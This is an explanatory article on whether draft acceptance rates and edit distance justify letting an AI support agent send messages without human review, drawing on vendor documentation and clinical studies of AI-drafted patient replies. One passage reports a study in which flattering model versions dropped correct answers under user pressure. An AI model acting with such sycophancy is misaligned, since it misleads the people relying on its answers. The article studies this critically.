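# Draft acceptance and edit rates as evidence that an AI agent can send messages on its own

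## The step from drafting to sending, and the argument made for it

An AI agent that answers messages is a program, usually one that runs on a large language model, that reads an incoming email or chat message, looks up what it needs and writes a reply. A firm can have the agent write drafts, which go out only if a person sends them, or allow autonomous sending, where the agent sends messages without a person approving them first. Many firms start with drafts and later let the agent send some kinds of message on its own. Promotion is the decision to make that change for a stated kind of message.

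While the agent is still drafting, the firm can track what people do with its drafts, usually with three measures. The acceptance rate is the share of drafts that reviewers approve. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the draft into the sent message. The override rate is the share of the agent's proposed decisions, such as refunding an order, that a person reverses or replaces. Firms often read good values as a sign that the agent no longer needs the reviewer, though it is hard to judge how much these measures show about readiness. Some firms set a promotion threshold, a value the measure must reach before the agent may send messages on its own.

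The customer-service industry also calls its human staff "agents". Here, "agent" always means the AI, and "reviewer" means the person who checks its drafts.

### How a drafting agent works

Front's *Accelerate responses with suggested replies [legacy]*, a help page from a company that sells shared-inbox software, describes the usual sequence. When a customer writes in, the software checks whether the message contains a question and whether a similar past conversation or a help article is relevant to it. If so, it writes a reply in the composer, the box where staff type their messages. If it finds nothing relevant, or finds conflicting facts, it writes no draft. So only some of the firm's mail gets drafts, and it is probably the easier part.

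The staff member opens the conversation, can check the draft's sources, and then sends the draft unchanged, edits it first, or deletes it and writes something else. Front closed this feature to new customers on October 6, 2026, and now points them to an AI agent that they can set up to do the same job. Human review of drafts is also common in other products. In Zendesk's support software, a person must approve every suggested reply before it goes out under their name, and can edit it or take over the conversation instead. The tool can also propose actions, which the reviewer can remove but not edit.

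Front adds the reviewer's final reply to the past conversations its software draws on for later drafts, whether the reviewer sent the draft unchanged, edited it or wrote a new one. This is how the drafts improve, but the software can also draw on mistakes that a reviewer let through.

### What the system can log

Products differ in what they keep, but between them they can record something at nearly every step:

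- When the message arrives: the time, and whether the agent wrote a draft or skipped the message. Front's software keeps a note of why it skipped one.
- When the agent writes: the text of the draft and the sources behind it.
- When a person opens the conversation: whether the draft appeared on the screen, at what time, and who was looking.
- When the person acts: whether they sent, edited or discarded the draft, and at what time.
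- After sending: the final text, which the firm can compare with the draft, and any rating the reviewer chose to give.

Time spent on the draft is the only item on the list that bears on whether anybody read it. Google Cloud provides fields for when a suggestion appeared and when a staff member clicked on it. For conversation summaries, according to Google Cloud's *Send feedback to Agent Assist*, the software uses a start time and a submit time to calculate how long the person spent reviewing or editing. These intervals show only the longest time the person could have spent reading. Someone who clicks on a 200-word reply two seconds after it appears cannot have read it first, but someone who takes four minutes may have been reading carefully or talking on the phone.

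Managers mostly see totals rather than single events. Zendesk's acceptance rate is the number of suggestions staff accepted divided by the number shown, and managers can split it by staff member, group and channel. A newer Zendesk dashboard, still in early access, compares reply and resolution times on tickets where staff used the AI with those on tickets where they did not. Front's *Copilot report [coming soon]* lists eligible replies, suggested replies, suggested replies sent, and suggested replies sent with minor edits, along with several reply and handling times. Front's *Suggested replies sent with minor edits* defines an edit as minor if the sent text is more than 70% similar to the draft, measured by character changes. In Microsoft's *Use Copilot analytics report*, an AI response counts as used once someone has copied text from it, and emails that contain drafted content are counted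 separately.

Logs of individual suggestions and edits can become available later than these totals. In January 2026, a product manager wrote in Zendesk's forum thread *Agent feedback in Copilot auto assist* that logs showing what the tool had suggested, who accepted it and what they edited would arrive in the coming weeks.

None of these fields records whether a reply was correct. The closest is a rating that some tools offer, such as Google's, which runs from fully correct to not correct. That rating is the opinion of the person who handled the draft, and they don't always give one.

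### What autonomous sending removes, and why firms want it

The technical change is tiny. The program now calls the send function instead of putting text into the composer. In Front's *Meet Autopilot* (2025), which answers customers' questions about the company's sending agent, a staff member describes comparing some of the agent's suggested replies with what colleagues sent and, if the suggestions are accurate, turning on a toggle for that topic. This could take a few minutes.

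Letting an agent send messages instead of drafting them removes the one point at which somebody could have stopped the message. Nylas, which sells developers a programming interface to users' mailboxes, says that a bad draft takes one click to fix, while nobody can call back a sent email. Nylas therefore limits autonomous sending to things like order confirmations, scheduling acknowledgements and routine status replies, and keeps a person in charge of anything that commits the company to money, contracts or a legal position. It also tells developers to run the agent in draft-only mode first and, once it is live, to log every decision, including decisions not to send.

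Once an agent sends a kind of message without review, the firm can no longer count approvals, edits or discards for it, which are the figures that justified the change. The firm has to rely on other signs of trouble, and these can be weak. For example, Front's *Automate complex workflows with Autopilot* counts an email conversation as resolved if no staff member sends a follow-up within 72 hours, so a conversation would count as resolved even if the customer got a wrong answer and gave up.

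The main attraction of letting an agent send messages is that it saves labour. Drafting saves typing, but a person still has to check each message before it goes out, which limits how fast replies can be sent. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, warns that uniform review greatly slows routine work, and recommends that low-risk, reversible actions go ahead without approval. Front advertises that its sending agent provides round-the-clock cover and answers routine questions in seconds, neither of which is possible if replies have to wait for staff to start work.

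Front charges $0.39 for a conversation in which the agent does part of the work and a person takes over, which includes drafting for review, and $0.89 for one that the agent resolves with no human reply. At an assumed labour cost of $20 an hour, the extra 50 cents would pay for 90 seconds of a reviewer's time. If review takes longer than that, the firm saves money by dropping it, before counting the cost of errors. Front earns more than twice as much per conversation when no person is involved, so it has a financial interest in customers making that change.

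Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues at T-Tech describe a deployed system in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026). Human operators first accept or correct the system's suggestions for the next step in a support case. A second model, the critic, learns from those responses when the system should hold back. The system then carries out high-confidence steps by itself and leaves uncertain ones to the operators. Borovkov and colleagues report that it automated 45% of sessions and cut average handling time by 39% without lowering the quality of support. These steps are actions in a business software interface rather than messages to customers, so the figures don't carry over directly. The design is still relevant because the system learns when to act alone partly from the operators' acceptances.

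Managers also face pressure from executives to implement AI. The research firm Gartner surveyed 321 customer-service leaders in September and October 2025 and found that 91% were under this pressure, and that over 80% of organisations expected to reduce the number of human staff within 18 months (IT-Online, *Blending human strengths with AI intelligence key for customer service*, 2026). By the spring, AI spending had surged while overall service budgets had barely grown, according to a further Gartner survey reported in Gibson's *AI spend by customer service surges* (2026).

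Staff savings have so far fallen well short of those expectations. In a later Gartner survey of 275 leaders, reported that November in *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026), only 21% said their organisations had cut human staff because of AI. Another 7% said theirs had already rehired people after earlier cuts. The surveys asked different people somewhat different questions, and the 18 months were not yet up, so this isn't a clean test of the forecast. But a manager who has promised savings and not yet delivered them has a reason to want the approval figures to look good enough.

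### An invented example

The retailer and all the numbers in this example are invented. The retailer's support agent writes 2,000 drafts in four weeks, with the following results.

| What reviewers did with the draft | Number of drafts |
|---|---|
| Never opened it | 100 |
| Opened it and sent it unchanged | 1,200 |
| Opened it, edited it and sent it | 500 |
| Opened it and discarded it | 200 |
| Total | 2,000 |

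Reviewers thus opened 1,900 drafts and changed or rejected 700 of them. In 20 of those 700 cases, the reviewer caught a material error, meaning one that would harm the recipient or the firm if the message were sent, such as a wrong fact, amount, promise or recipient. Reviewers changed or rejected the other 680 for other reasons, perhaps because they wanted a warmer greeting or a shorter answer.

To get the number 20, someone has to read the edits and judge which ones mattered. The log records only the changes themselves, such as a reviewer changing "14 days" to "30 days". There is no corresponding number for the 1,200 drafts that went out unchanged, because reviewers corrected nothing in them.

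### The argument for promotion

Suppose the retailer's support manager now proposes to let the agent send on its own. The case will probably sound like the one that Matthew Meeks, Front's Director of Product Education, makes from his own team's practice. Meeks (2026), in *4 Front AI tips to launch you off the ground*, writes that once the AI consistently drafts perfect responses on a topic, he is comfortable removing his team's review. His main indicator is a score for how similar the drafts are to what the team would send. He aims for 80%, though he would prefer 100%. Other firms use other measures and other cut-offs, but the reasoning is much the same, and it has more steps than its usual one-sentence form suggests:

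1. If a reviewer sent a draft unchanged, the draft was good enough to send.
2. If a draft had been bad, the reviewer would have stopped it.
3. Future messages will resemble past ones.
4. The errors that remain are tolerable.

Therefore the agent can send messages of this kind on its own.

The first two premises are logically close, because if reviewers stop every bad draft, whatever they let through was good enough. But premise 1 is about the drafts, in the retailer's case the 1,200 that went out untouched. It could be true even if nobody had read them, provided the agent happened to make no mistakes. Premise 2 is about the reviewers, and it is the manager's reason for believing premise 1 without checking the 1,200 replies again. It also determines whether the 20 material errors the reviewers found are all there were in the drafts they opened. If reviewers miss some, perhaps because they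 approve without reading, 20 is an undercount.

Premise 3 applies the record to later messages. The retailer has four weeks of messages, and the manager wants to rely on them for the months after, which may include a product recall or a holiday sale. The agent also has to stay much the same, but a vendor may replace the underlying model. Where sent replies become material for later drafts, as they do at Front, that material could start to include the agent's own unreviewed messages.

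Premise 4 is partly a value judgement, since a wrong opening time and a wrong refund are not equally bad. The errors that "remain" also include the kind that reviewers have been catching, which is easy to miss. If the agent had sent all 2,000 messages itself, customers would have received the 20 material errors that reviewers corrected, along with any in the drafts that reviewers passed or never opened. The firm would therefore have to tolerate the agent's error rate without a reviewer, but all four weeks of figures come from a process that had one.

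The following sections test these premises. Much of the controlled evidence comes from outside retail. It covers clinicians who answer patients using AI drafts and programmers who approve the actions of coding tools.

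## Acceptance rate: what is counted and what it measures

The retailer's manager will probably begin the case for promoting the agent with its acceptance rate, the share of drafts that reviewers let through. Reviewers sent 1,200 of the 2,000 drafts unchanged, edited and sent 500, discarded 200 and never opened 100. The rate can range from 60% to 99%, depending on which drafts the manager counts as accepted and which total the manager divides by.

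| Rate | Calculation | What the manager learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1,200 sent unchanged ÷ 2,000 written | How much of the agent's output reached customers as written |
| 63% | 1,200 sent unchanged ÷ 1,900 opened | How often a reviewer who opened a draft sent it without changes |
| 71% | 1,200 sent unchanged ÷ 1,700 sent | How many of the drafts that went out did so word for word |
| 85% | 1,700 sent, edited or not ÷ 2,000 written | How often a draft gave staff something to work from |
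| 89% | 1,700 sent, edited or not ÷ 1,900 opened | How often a reviewer who opened a draft thought it worth using |
| 99% | 1,880 with no material error corrected ÷ 1,900 opened | How often reviewers found nothing that would have done harm |

All six rates are correct, but a promotion threshold of, say, 80% is ambiguous unless the firm specifies which rate it means. The retailer's agent fails that threshold on the three unchanged-send rates, which count only drafts sent exactly as the agent wrote them, and passes on the other three.

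The 71% rate is the one to avoid because it leaves out discarded drafts. If reviewers got tired of fixing poor drafts and discarded 300 of the 500 they would otherwise have edited, only 1,400 drafts would go out. The rate would then rise to 86%, enough to pass, even though the drafts themselves had not changed.

The only difference between the 60% and the 63% is that the 60% includes the 100 drafts that nobody opened, perhaps because a colleague had already phoned the customer. A manager who wants to know whether the agent is worth its price should use the 60%, but the 63% is the better measure of what reviewers thought of its work, because no reviewer judged the unopened drafts.

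The 99% acceptance rate is the figure most relevant to whether the agent can send messages on its own, and also the easiest to misread. It looks like an accuracy rate, but it counts a draft as a success even when the reviewer missed an error in it.

The table leaves out messages for which the agent wrote no draft. If the retailer's agent had also skipped 500 messages, staff would have sent its drafts unchanged for 1,200 of 2,500 messages, or 48%. Leaving out the skipped messages is reasonable as long as the agent will keep skipping them after promotion. If the firm later tells it to answer everything, the old rate doesn't cover the messages it used to skip.

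### What clinicians do with drafted replies

The best field data on acceptance come from hospitals. Patients write to their clinicians through an online portal, and since 2023 the electronic health record company Epic has offered replies drafted by OpenAI's GPT-4. The clinician sees the message and the draft, then clicks to start from either the draft or a blank reply. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found 23 studies of AI-drafted replies. Seven of them took place in live use, all with GPT-4 in Epic's software. Average use in the pilots was no higher than 20%.

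In these studies, a draft usually counts as "used" if the clinician clicked on it. This measure is closest to the retailer's 85% and 89%, which also count edited drafts, but it is looser than either because a clinician can click on a draft and then delete all of it.

The 20% comes from *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024), a study of 162 primary care and gastroenterology clinicians at Stanford who had drafts for five weeks in July and August 2023. The figure is the mean of the clinicians' individual rates, so a doctor who answered three messages counts as much as a nurse who answered 200. The clinicians' averages imply that together they used about 1,400 drafts. That is 14.5% of the 9,621 replies for which a draft was available, and 11% of all 12,844 replies.

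The choice of average matters most when some people answer few messages. Among Stanford's gastroenterology physicians and advanced practice staff, the average of each person's rate was 24%. But each person used an average of 1.1 drafts across an average of 12.9 replies where a draft was available, which is less than 9%. A support team with many part-time reviewers could easily have a gap of that size.

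*Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,596 uses among 21,323 drafts in nine Colorado clinics between September 2023 and March 2024. The resulting rate of 12% is a share of all drafts the software wrote, including any for messages that nobody answered.

Mandal and colleagues (2025) report in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* that software at a large health system in New York wrote drafts for all messages, including the 80% that received no response. They put use by 75 staff at 19.4% and call it low. If that is a share of the answered messages, staff used only about 4% of all drafts. If it is a share of all drafts, nearly every reply started from one, which would be odd to call low.

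The highest rate comes from a Dutch university hospital in Groningen, where 100 physicians sent 919 replies between March and June 2024 and started from the draft in 58% of them. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, compared each draft with the message sent. The word overlap reached 10% in only 227 of the 529 replies that started from a draft, so the draft contributed noticeably to about 25% of all replies. The orthopaedic surgeons started from the draft in all 27 of their replies, but in more than half of those almost none of the draft remained. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suggest that some physicians may have clicked on the draft when they meant to start with a blank page.

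*Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers* (Afshar, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 27 physicians at UW Health in Wisconsin used 1,327 of 7,605 drafts (17.5%) between April and December 2023. They sent 18 drafts exactly as the model wrote them and another 184 nearly unchanged, together 2.7% of all drafts. The figure comparable to the retailer's invented 60% is the 0.2% sent exactly as written.

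### The same agent with different reviewers

After the main Wisconsin study ended, 17 nurses joined the physicians and the hospital provided more training. Over the next two months, staff used 920 of 2,573 drafts, or 35.8%, about twice the earlier rate. Afshar and colleagues link the rise to the nurses and the training. Because both changes happened at once, their separate effects are unknown, but neither is an improvement in the drafts.

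Nurses responded more favorably to drafts than doctors did at one site, but less favorably at another. In Colorado, 11 of 12 nurses said the drafts let them reply more quickly, compared with 20 of 43 physicians and advanced practice staff. In Stanford's primary care clinics, nurses had the lowest mean acceptance rate, at 11%, and clinical pharmacists the highest, at 44%, though there were only four nurses and eight pharmacists. English and colleagues suggest that the groups may differ because doctors get the more complex messages.

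An acceptance rate therefore depends on the messages and the reviewers as well as the drafts. If the retailer moved refund disputes to a senior team, the rate in the general queue would probably go up the same week, even if the agent hadn't changed.

All the use rates above come from GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, and current models are much better. There seems to be no published use rate from a live deployment of a 2026 model. The closest evidence is *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), in which six clinicians rated replies to 51 patient messages without knowing which system had written them. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.27 and 4.39 for the hospital's own systems, which ran on the 2025 models GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The clinicians also thought the newer drafts would need less editing,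 but they didn't have to edit or send any of them.

Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) is less favourable. It covers a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, which found that drafts often missed clinical context and needed editing by a physician. Newer models may well get higher acceptance rates than 12% to 20%, but how much higher is unknown. The problems with denominators and reviewers don't depend on the model.

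### Why reviewers reject drafts that contain no error

In August 2023 the Wisconsin hospital rewrote the prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each message. Physicians liked the new drafts better, and the share they gave a thumbs-down fell from 12.0% to 8.2%. But they didn't use more of the drafts, as they would have if acceptance followed quality. They used 778 of 3,882 drafts before the change and 549 of 3,723 after it. The raw difference wasn't statistically significant, but after accounting for differences between physicians, Afshar and colleagues found that use had fallen.

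The researchers suggest that the explanation is habit, and that the physicians may have made up their minds about the drafts early on and stopped considering them. That would fit the jump in use when newcomers arrived, though the study didn't test it. Habit can't be the whole explanation everywhere, because use in New York rose from 12% to 20% as the health system refined its prompts.

Stanford's clinicians also complained that drafts were wordy and had a "robotic" tone, according to the summary in *A Review on Artificial Intelligence as a Solution to Burnout*. Mandal and colleagues found that physicians favoured shorter drafts while clinical support staff preferred more empathetic ones, so a single house style will lower acceptance in one group or the other.

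Other edits add local detail. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery, some from scratch and some by editing drafts. The drafts were generally accurate, and much of the editing adapted general answers to local practice and local patients' expectations. Similarly, a shop assistant may edit a draft that was already fine to add that the Leeds branch closes early on Sundays.

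Writing a reply from scratch is often no slower than using a draft, so a doctor who can answer in two sentences can ignore a correct draft without losing time. In Groningen, replies written from a blank page had a median length of 34 words, against 54 for those that kept a meaningful part of the draft. Physicians who kept part of the draft spent less time writing but more time reading before they began, and the median total time was 153 seconds with the draft and 157 without. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result among 122 physicians, for whom drafts were associated with longer reading times and no change in reply times.

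Reviewers may also stop reading the drafts. When software writes a draft for every message, staff have to sift through a constant stream of text, much of it irrelevant. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* suggests this as one reason for low use. Some good drafts will go unused only because so many of the others are useless.

### Why reviewers accept drafts that contain errors

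Acceptance carries some information about quality. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, ran an error checker built on a language model over the drafts for 1,570 Stanford messages from October 2024 to January 2025. Clinicians had used 132 of those drafts. The checker flagged 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per unused one, so the clinicians were clearly selecting for quality to some extent.

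They were better at screening out some errors than others. Used drafts had noticeably fewer incomplete answers, wrong names in the greeting and details from another patient's chart. But a few subtle faults were slightly more common in used drafts than in unused ones, such as failing to escalate an urgent case or leaving out advice on when to seek further help. This makes sense, since a wrong name is visible at a glance, but noticing missing advice requires working out what the answer should have contained.

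The study is only weak evidence that reviewers let subtle faults through, though it is better evidence that they filter out obvious ones. The checker flagged only 36 errors in the used drafts, and the largest of these increases was 1.1 percentage points, or one or two cases. In a test on 100 messages, the checker's detailed labels matched a physician's exactly only half the time, and it found errors in 36 drafts while the physician found them in 57. The clinicians may also have fixed some of the errors after clicking on the draft.

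Fluent writing probably makes subtle faults harder to see. Sarah Preum, an assistant professor at Dartmouth, told Patient Care Online that AI "can sound like a doctor but not think like one". Spelling mistakes and muddled sentences used to be a reasonable sign of a careless writer. Reviewers lose that clue with a language model, because it writes clean, confident prose whether or not the facts are right.

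People may also approve of text because it is agreeable. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), Naveed and Fain tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, two were told to use different levels of flattery, and a baseline had no special instructions. On factual questions where a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the most flattering version 8.7%.

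Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. The accuracy-first version, which had stuck to correct answers best under pressure, got the worst ratings. On a five-point scale, it averaged 3.66 for respect, against 4.47 for the most flattering version, and 3.73 for trust, against 4.26 for the baseline.

That doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on the factual questions but approval in the discussions, where there was often no right answer, a limit they acknowledge. Their instructions also changed the model's warmth along with its willingness to agree, so participants may just have disliked a cooler manner. Neither flattering version scored significantly higher than the baseline. In a separate study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the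 versions, and the quality of their final emails did not differ detectably between versions.

This study is hard to generalize to draft review because its participants were rating a machine that disagreed with them, while a reviewer reads a draft meant for somebody else. But it does show that approval can be a poor guide to which version of a model is more accurate. At the retailer, agreeableness might matter most when a customer asks for something the policy doesn't allow. A warm draft that grants the refund is more pleasant to approve than a correct one that refuses it, and it spares the reviewer an argument.

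The other likely reason is haste. In a survey of healthcare professionals who use AI to write clinical documents such as discharge summaries, *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* found that respondents checked an average of 70% of outputs line by line, and that those who trusted the AI more checked less thoroughly. Reviewers can approve outputs they haven't checked line by line just because earlier drafts were fine.

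### What a low rate and a high rate support

A firm can conclude from a low acceptance rate that these reviewers don't find these drafts very useful as written for these messages. The drafts may still be correct, and staff may still benefit from them. In the Stanford pilot, use was low and reply times didn't change, but the 73 clinicians who completed surveys before and after it reported a drop in task load from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale. The pilot had no comparison group, so something other than the drafts may have caused the drop.

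A low rate is still a good reason not to let the agent send messages on its own yet. When reviewers rewrite nearly everything, the firm has almost no experience of what happens when customers receive the agent's own wording. The sensible next step is to read a sample of the edited and discarded drafts and sort them by why reviewers changed or rejected them. At the retailer, few of the changes corrected a material error, so improving the greeting could raise the acceptance rate more than improving factual accuracy.

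If the acceptance rate is the share of opened drafts that were sent unchanged, a high rate is evidence that the drafts seldom contain faults that these reviewers notice and think worth fixing. On the Stanford evidence, it probably means that glaring mistakes are rare. But the rate can also be high because low-quality parts of drafts reach patients unedited, which *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) calls "irresponsibility".

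The reviewers' corrections set a minimum for the error rate. The retailer's reviewers found material errors in 20 of the 1,900 drafts they opened, so at least 20 drafts, or about 1.1%, contained one. If they caught only half of the faulty drafts, the true number would be 40, or 2.1%. The acceptance figures don't set a maximum. To set one, the firm needs evidence that doesn't depend on the same reviewers, such as a silent trial, in which the agent writes drafts that the people writing the replies never see.

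A rising rate needs the same caution. If the retailer's rate rose from 63% to 80% by the end of the summer, the agent might have improved, but the manager would first have to rule out changes in the reviewers, the mix of messages, the time people had to read, and the way the software counts an acceptance.

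## Edit distance: how much was changed and how much it mattered

An acceptance rate treats all edited drafts alike, whether the reviewer fixed a comma or rewrote the whole message. Edit distance measures how much the reviewer changed, and software can calculate it by comparing the draft with the sent message. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients and reports that edit distance and message length are common measures.

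A manager who sees a small edit distance may overestimate how good the draft was, because a tiny edit can correct a serious error, and reviewers who start from a draft tend to leave in things they would never have written themselves.

### How to calculate it

The usual measure of edit distance is Levenshtein distance, named after the mathematician who described it in 1965. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Suppose the retailer's agent drafts "Your order ships today." and the reviewer sends "Your order ships on Monday." Changing "today" to "Monday" takes two edits, substituting "M" for "t" and inserting an "n". Inserting "on" and a space takes three more, so the distance is 5.

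Software finds the smallest number by working up from the beginning of both texts. Call the distance between the first i characters of the draft and the first j characters of the sent message d(i, j). If one of the texts is empty, the distance is the length of the other. Otherwise it is the smallest of three numbers:

- d(i−1, j) + 1, which deletes a character from the draft
- d(i, j−1) + 1, which inserts a character from the sent message
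- d(i−1, j−1) + c, where c is 0 if the two characters match and 1 if one has to replace the other

The software calculates the distance between the complete texts last. This distance measures only the difference between the two texts, so if a reviewer types a paragraph and then deletes it, the distance doesn't increase.

Five edits are a lot in a short message but few in a long one, so firms often divide by length. Dividing by the longer text (27 characters) gives 19%. Dividing by the draft (23 characters) gives 22%, a measure that can exceed 100% if the reviewer writes something much longer. Firms can also count words. The reviewer inserted one word and replaced another, which is 40% of the five words sent or 50% of the four drafted. This draft would therefore meet a promotion threshold of "less than 25% edited" if the firm counted characters but not if it counted words.

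Published figures vary even more than this. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues, who studied the Groningen physicians, calculate the percentage of "words adjusted" as the difference in length between the draft and the reply, divided by the length of the draft. A physician who replaced every word would score 0% if the reply was as long as the draft.

They also report two scores for how many words the texts share, and these can differ widely. For the 302 replies that started from a draft but kept less than 10% of it by BLEU-1, the median BLEU-1 was 1% and the median ROUGE-1 was 58%. Anyone comparing two vendors' figures should first ask for the formulas.

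### What the translation industry learned

Translation companies have been counting edits for much longer. Their staff often correct machine translations instead of translating from scratch, a job known as post-editing. In 2006, Matthew Snover and colleagues proposed the human-targeted translation edit rate, or HTER. To calculate it, a fluent speaker changes the machine translation just enough to make it read well and carry the right meaning. HTER is usually the number of word edits divided by the number of words in the corrected version, so if three edits produce a 20-word sentence, the HTER is 15%. Moving a phrase counts as a single edit, whereas under Levenshtein distance it usually counts as a deletion and an insertion for each word.

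Researchers ask for the smallest correction because a sentence has many good translations. If they compared the machine's version with an independent translation, they would penalise the machine for every harmless difference in wording.

HTER is reliable only if the editing is good, though. Post-editors often rewrite acceptable phrases because they would have put them differently, which makes the machine look worse than it is. Translators call these preferential edits, and post-editing guidelines commonly tell staff to keep as much of the machine's text as they can. Post-editors also miss errors, which makes the machine look better than it is, so an agency with careless editors could get a misleadingly low HTER.

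Both problems are probably worse in customer support. A translator can check the translation against the original sentence beside it, but a support reviewer has to look up the order to know whether the refund is right. Support reviewers also aren't usually told to make only the necessary changes, and they edit until they are happy to send the message.

Translation researchers also separate the number of edits from the effort behind them, because it can take a long time to decide on a one-word change. The nine ophthalmologists in the study by Sharma and colleagues took almost as long to edit a draft (50 seconds on average) as to write an answer from scratch (52 seconds). One of them complained of "a maze of information" in the drafts. Some researchers therefore ask people to rate the effort directly. On the four-point scale used by Cao and colleagues, clinicians gave Epic's drafts an average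 of 2.38 for expected editing effort, compared with 1.46 and 1.41 for the hospital's newer systems.

### Small edits that matter and large ones that don't

Suppose the retailer's agent writes a 330-character reply telling a customer she will get $40 back when the retailer owes her $400. The reviewer adds a zero. This corrects a material error but changes the draft by only one character, or 0.3%. The edit distance would also be 1 if the draft had been right and the reviewer had added the zero by mistake, because it doesn't depend on which version is correct.

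Suppose instead that the refund amount was right but the reviewer found the draft stuffy. She replaces "Dear Ms Patel, thank you for reaching out to us." with "Hi Priya!" and "Please do not hesitate to contact us with any further questions. Kind regards" with "Cheers". This takes 23 word edits, or 38% of the draft's length, and doesn't harm the customer. Under Front's 70% similarity rule, the refund correction counts as a minor edit, but the new greeting and sign-off probably don't.

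Averaging makes the important edits even harder to see. Suppose 300 of the retailer's 500 edited drafts needed only that new greeting and sign-off, and 15 had a wrong amount that took one word to fix. The greetings and sign-offs would account for 6,900 word edits, and the wrong amounts would account for 15. If the number of wrong amounts doubled and reviewers caught every one, the average distance across the 1,700 sent drafts would rise by less than 0.01 words. If the firm instead added the reviewers' preferred greeting and sign-off to the agent's instructions, the average would fall by about four words, but the agent would make as many errors as before.

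Real edits show the same mismatch. Sharma and colleagues gave doctors a draft that answered "No" when a patient asked whether surgeons put a needle in the eye during cataract surgery. One doctor changed the answer to "Yes" and rewrote the rest of the sentence. Another draft told patients not to eat for six hours before the operation. Two hours is enough under local anaesthetic, so correcting the draft means changing "six" to "two", an edit of three characters.

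*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, the study of physicians in San Diego, prints some drafts next to the replies that physicians sent. One 103-word draft suggested that a patient with elbow pain might need an x-ray or physical therapy. The physician sent a 59-word reply saying that an x-ray was unlikely to show much without an acute injury and that an examination should come first. The physician kept only the draft's opening sentence, which said they were glad the patient's knee had improved. Measured by edit distance, this would correctly count as a heavy edit.

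The Groningen formula would do worse with another case from the same study, where the draft had 160 words and the reply 173. The physician kept the Fourth of July greeting, the praise for the patient's weight loss and the good wishes for a trip to Thailand. About 70% of the draft's words remain in the reply, and the formula would give an adjustment of 8%. But the draft offered to prescribe a 1.75 mg dose and recommended an appointment to discuss it. The physician instead expressed concern about the strength of the dose and asked what the patient thought of the risk of side effects.

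### Comparing content instead of wording

EditJudge, a measure designed for language-model drafts, tries to get around this by comparing what the texts mean. It comes from *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, the paper behind the Dartmouth analysis of 146,000 conversations. The method starts with a reply that a clinician wrote without seeing the draft. Software splits the reply into sentences, and for each one a language model searches the draft for matching content that the clinician would not have to rewrite. A reply sentence with no match is an expected addition, and any sentence left over in the draft is an expected deletion.

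Suppose the clinician wrote five sentences, the draft has ten, and two of them match. The clinician would need to add three sentences and delete eight. Precision, the share of the draft worth keeping, is 2 out of 10, or 20%. Recall, the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already covers, is 2 out of 5, or 40%. EditJudge combines them into one score:

2 × matches ÷ (2 × matches + additions + deletions) = 4 ÷ 15 = 27%

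On 100 partly synthetic messages, the best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 26% when its prompt listed the themes that good replies cover. The best of the small models that the Dartmouth team trained scored 25%. When the team tested small models against 300 replies that clinicians had sent to patients, the best training method averaged only 15%.

The Dartmouth team interprets the top scores as a 25–26% reduction in clinicians' edits, but that saving applies only to someone who would otherwise delete the whole draft and write a new reply. In the example, that person would make 15 edits, deleting ten sentences and adding five, whereas working from the draft takes 11. A clinician who starts with a blank reply only has to write five sentences.

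The scores are also estimates, because no clinician edited these drafts. The team used about 144,000 of the conversations to train models and tested the drafts on sets totalling 700 messages. Patient Care Online reports that the team plans to measure actual editing time.

The study's most useful finding for a firm may be how little the clinicians' replies had in common. When the team treated one clinician's reply as the draft for another's, across three clinicians and 40 messages, the average score was 24%. Two experienced people answering the same message may agree on only a fraction of the content, so a draft can be very different from what the reviewer would have written without being wrong. It would make little sense to require an agent to match a reviewer's replies more closely than a colleague does.

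The comparison also reveals omissions. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, whereas models without special prompts or training did so in 2%. In one case reported by Patient Care Online, an AI draft suggested that a 32-year-old woman with persistent nausea adjust her diet. The physician asked whether she might be pregnant, a question that would take a short edit to add.

### Sorting edits by what they change

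To find out which edits matter, someone has to read them. Five labels are enough for most support messages:

| Label | What the reviewer did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual correction | Fixed a wrong statement about the customer, order or product | "$40" becomes "$400" |
| Policy correction | Fixed a promise or permission that the firm's rules don't allow | "Return it within 60 days" becomes "within 30 days" |
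| Missing information | Added something the customer needs, including a question | "The return label expires on Friday" |
| Tone | Brought the draft into line with the firm's agreed style | A formal greeting becomes a friendly one |
| Personal preference | Changed something that a second reviewer would probably have left alone | "Shortly" becomes "soon" |

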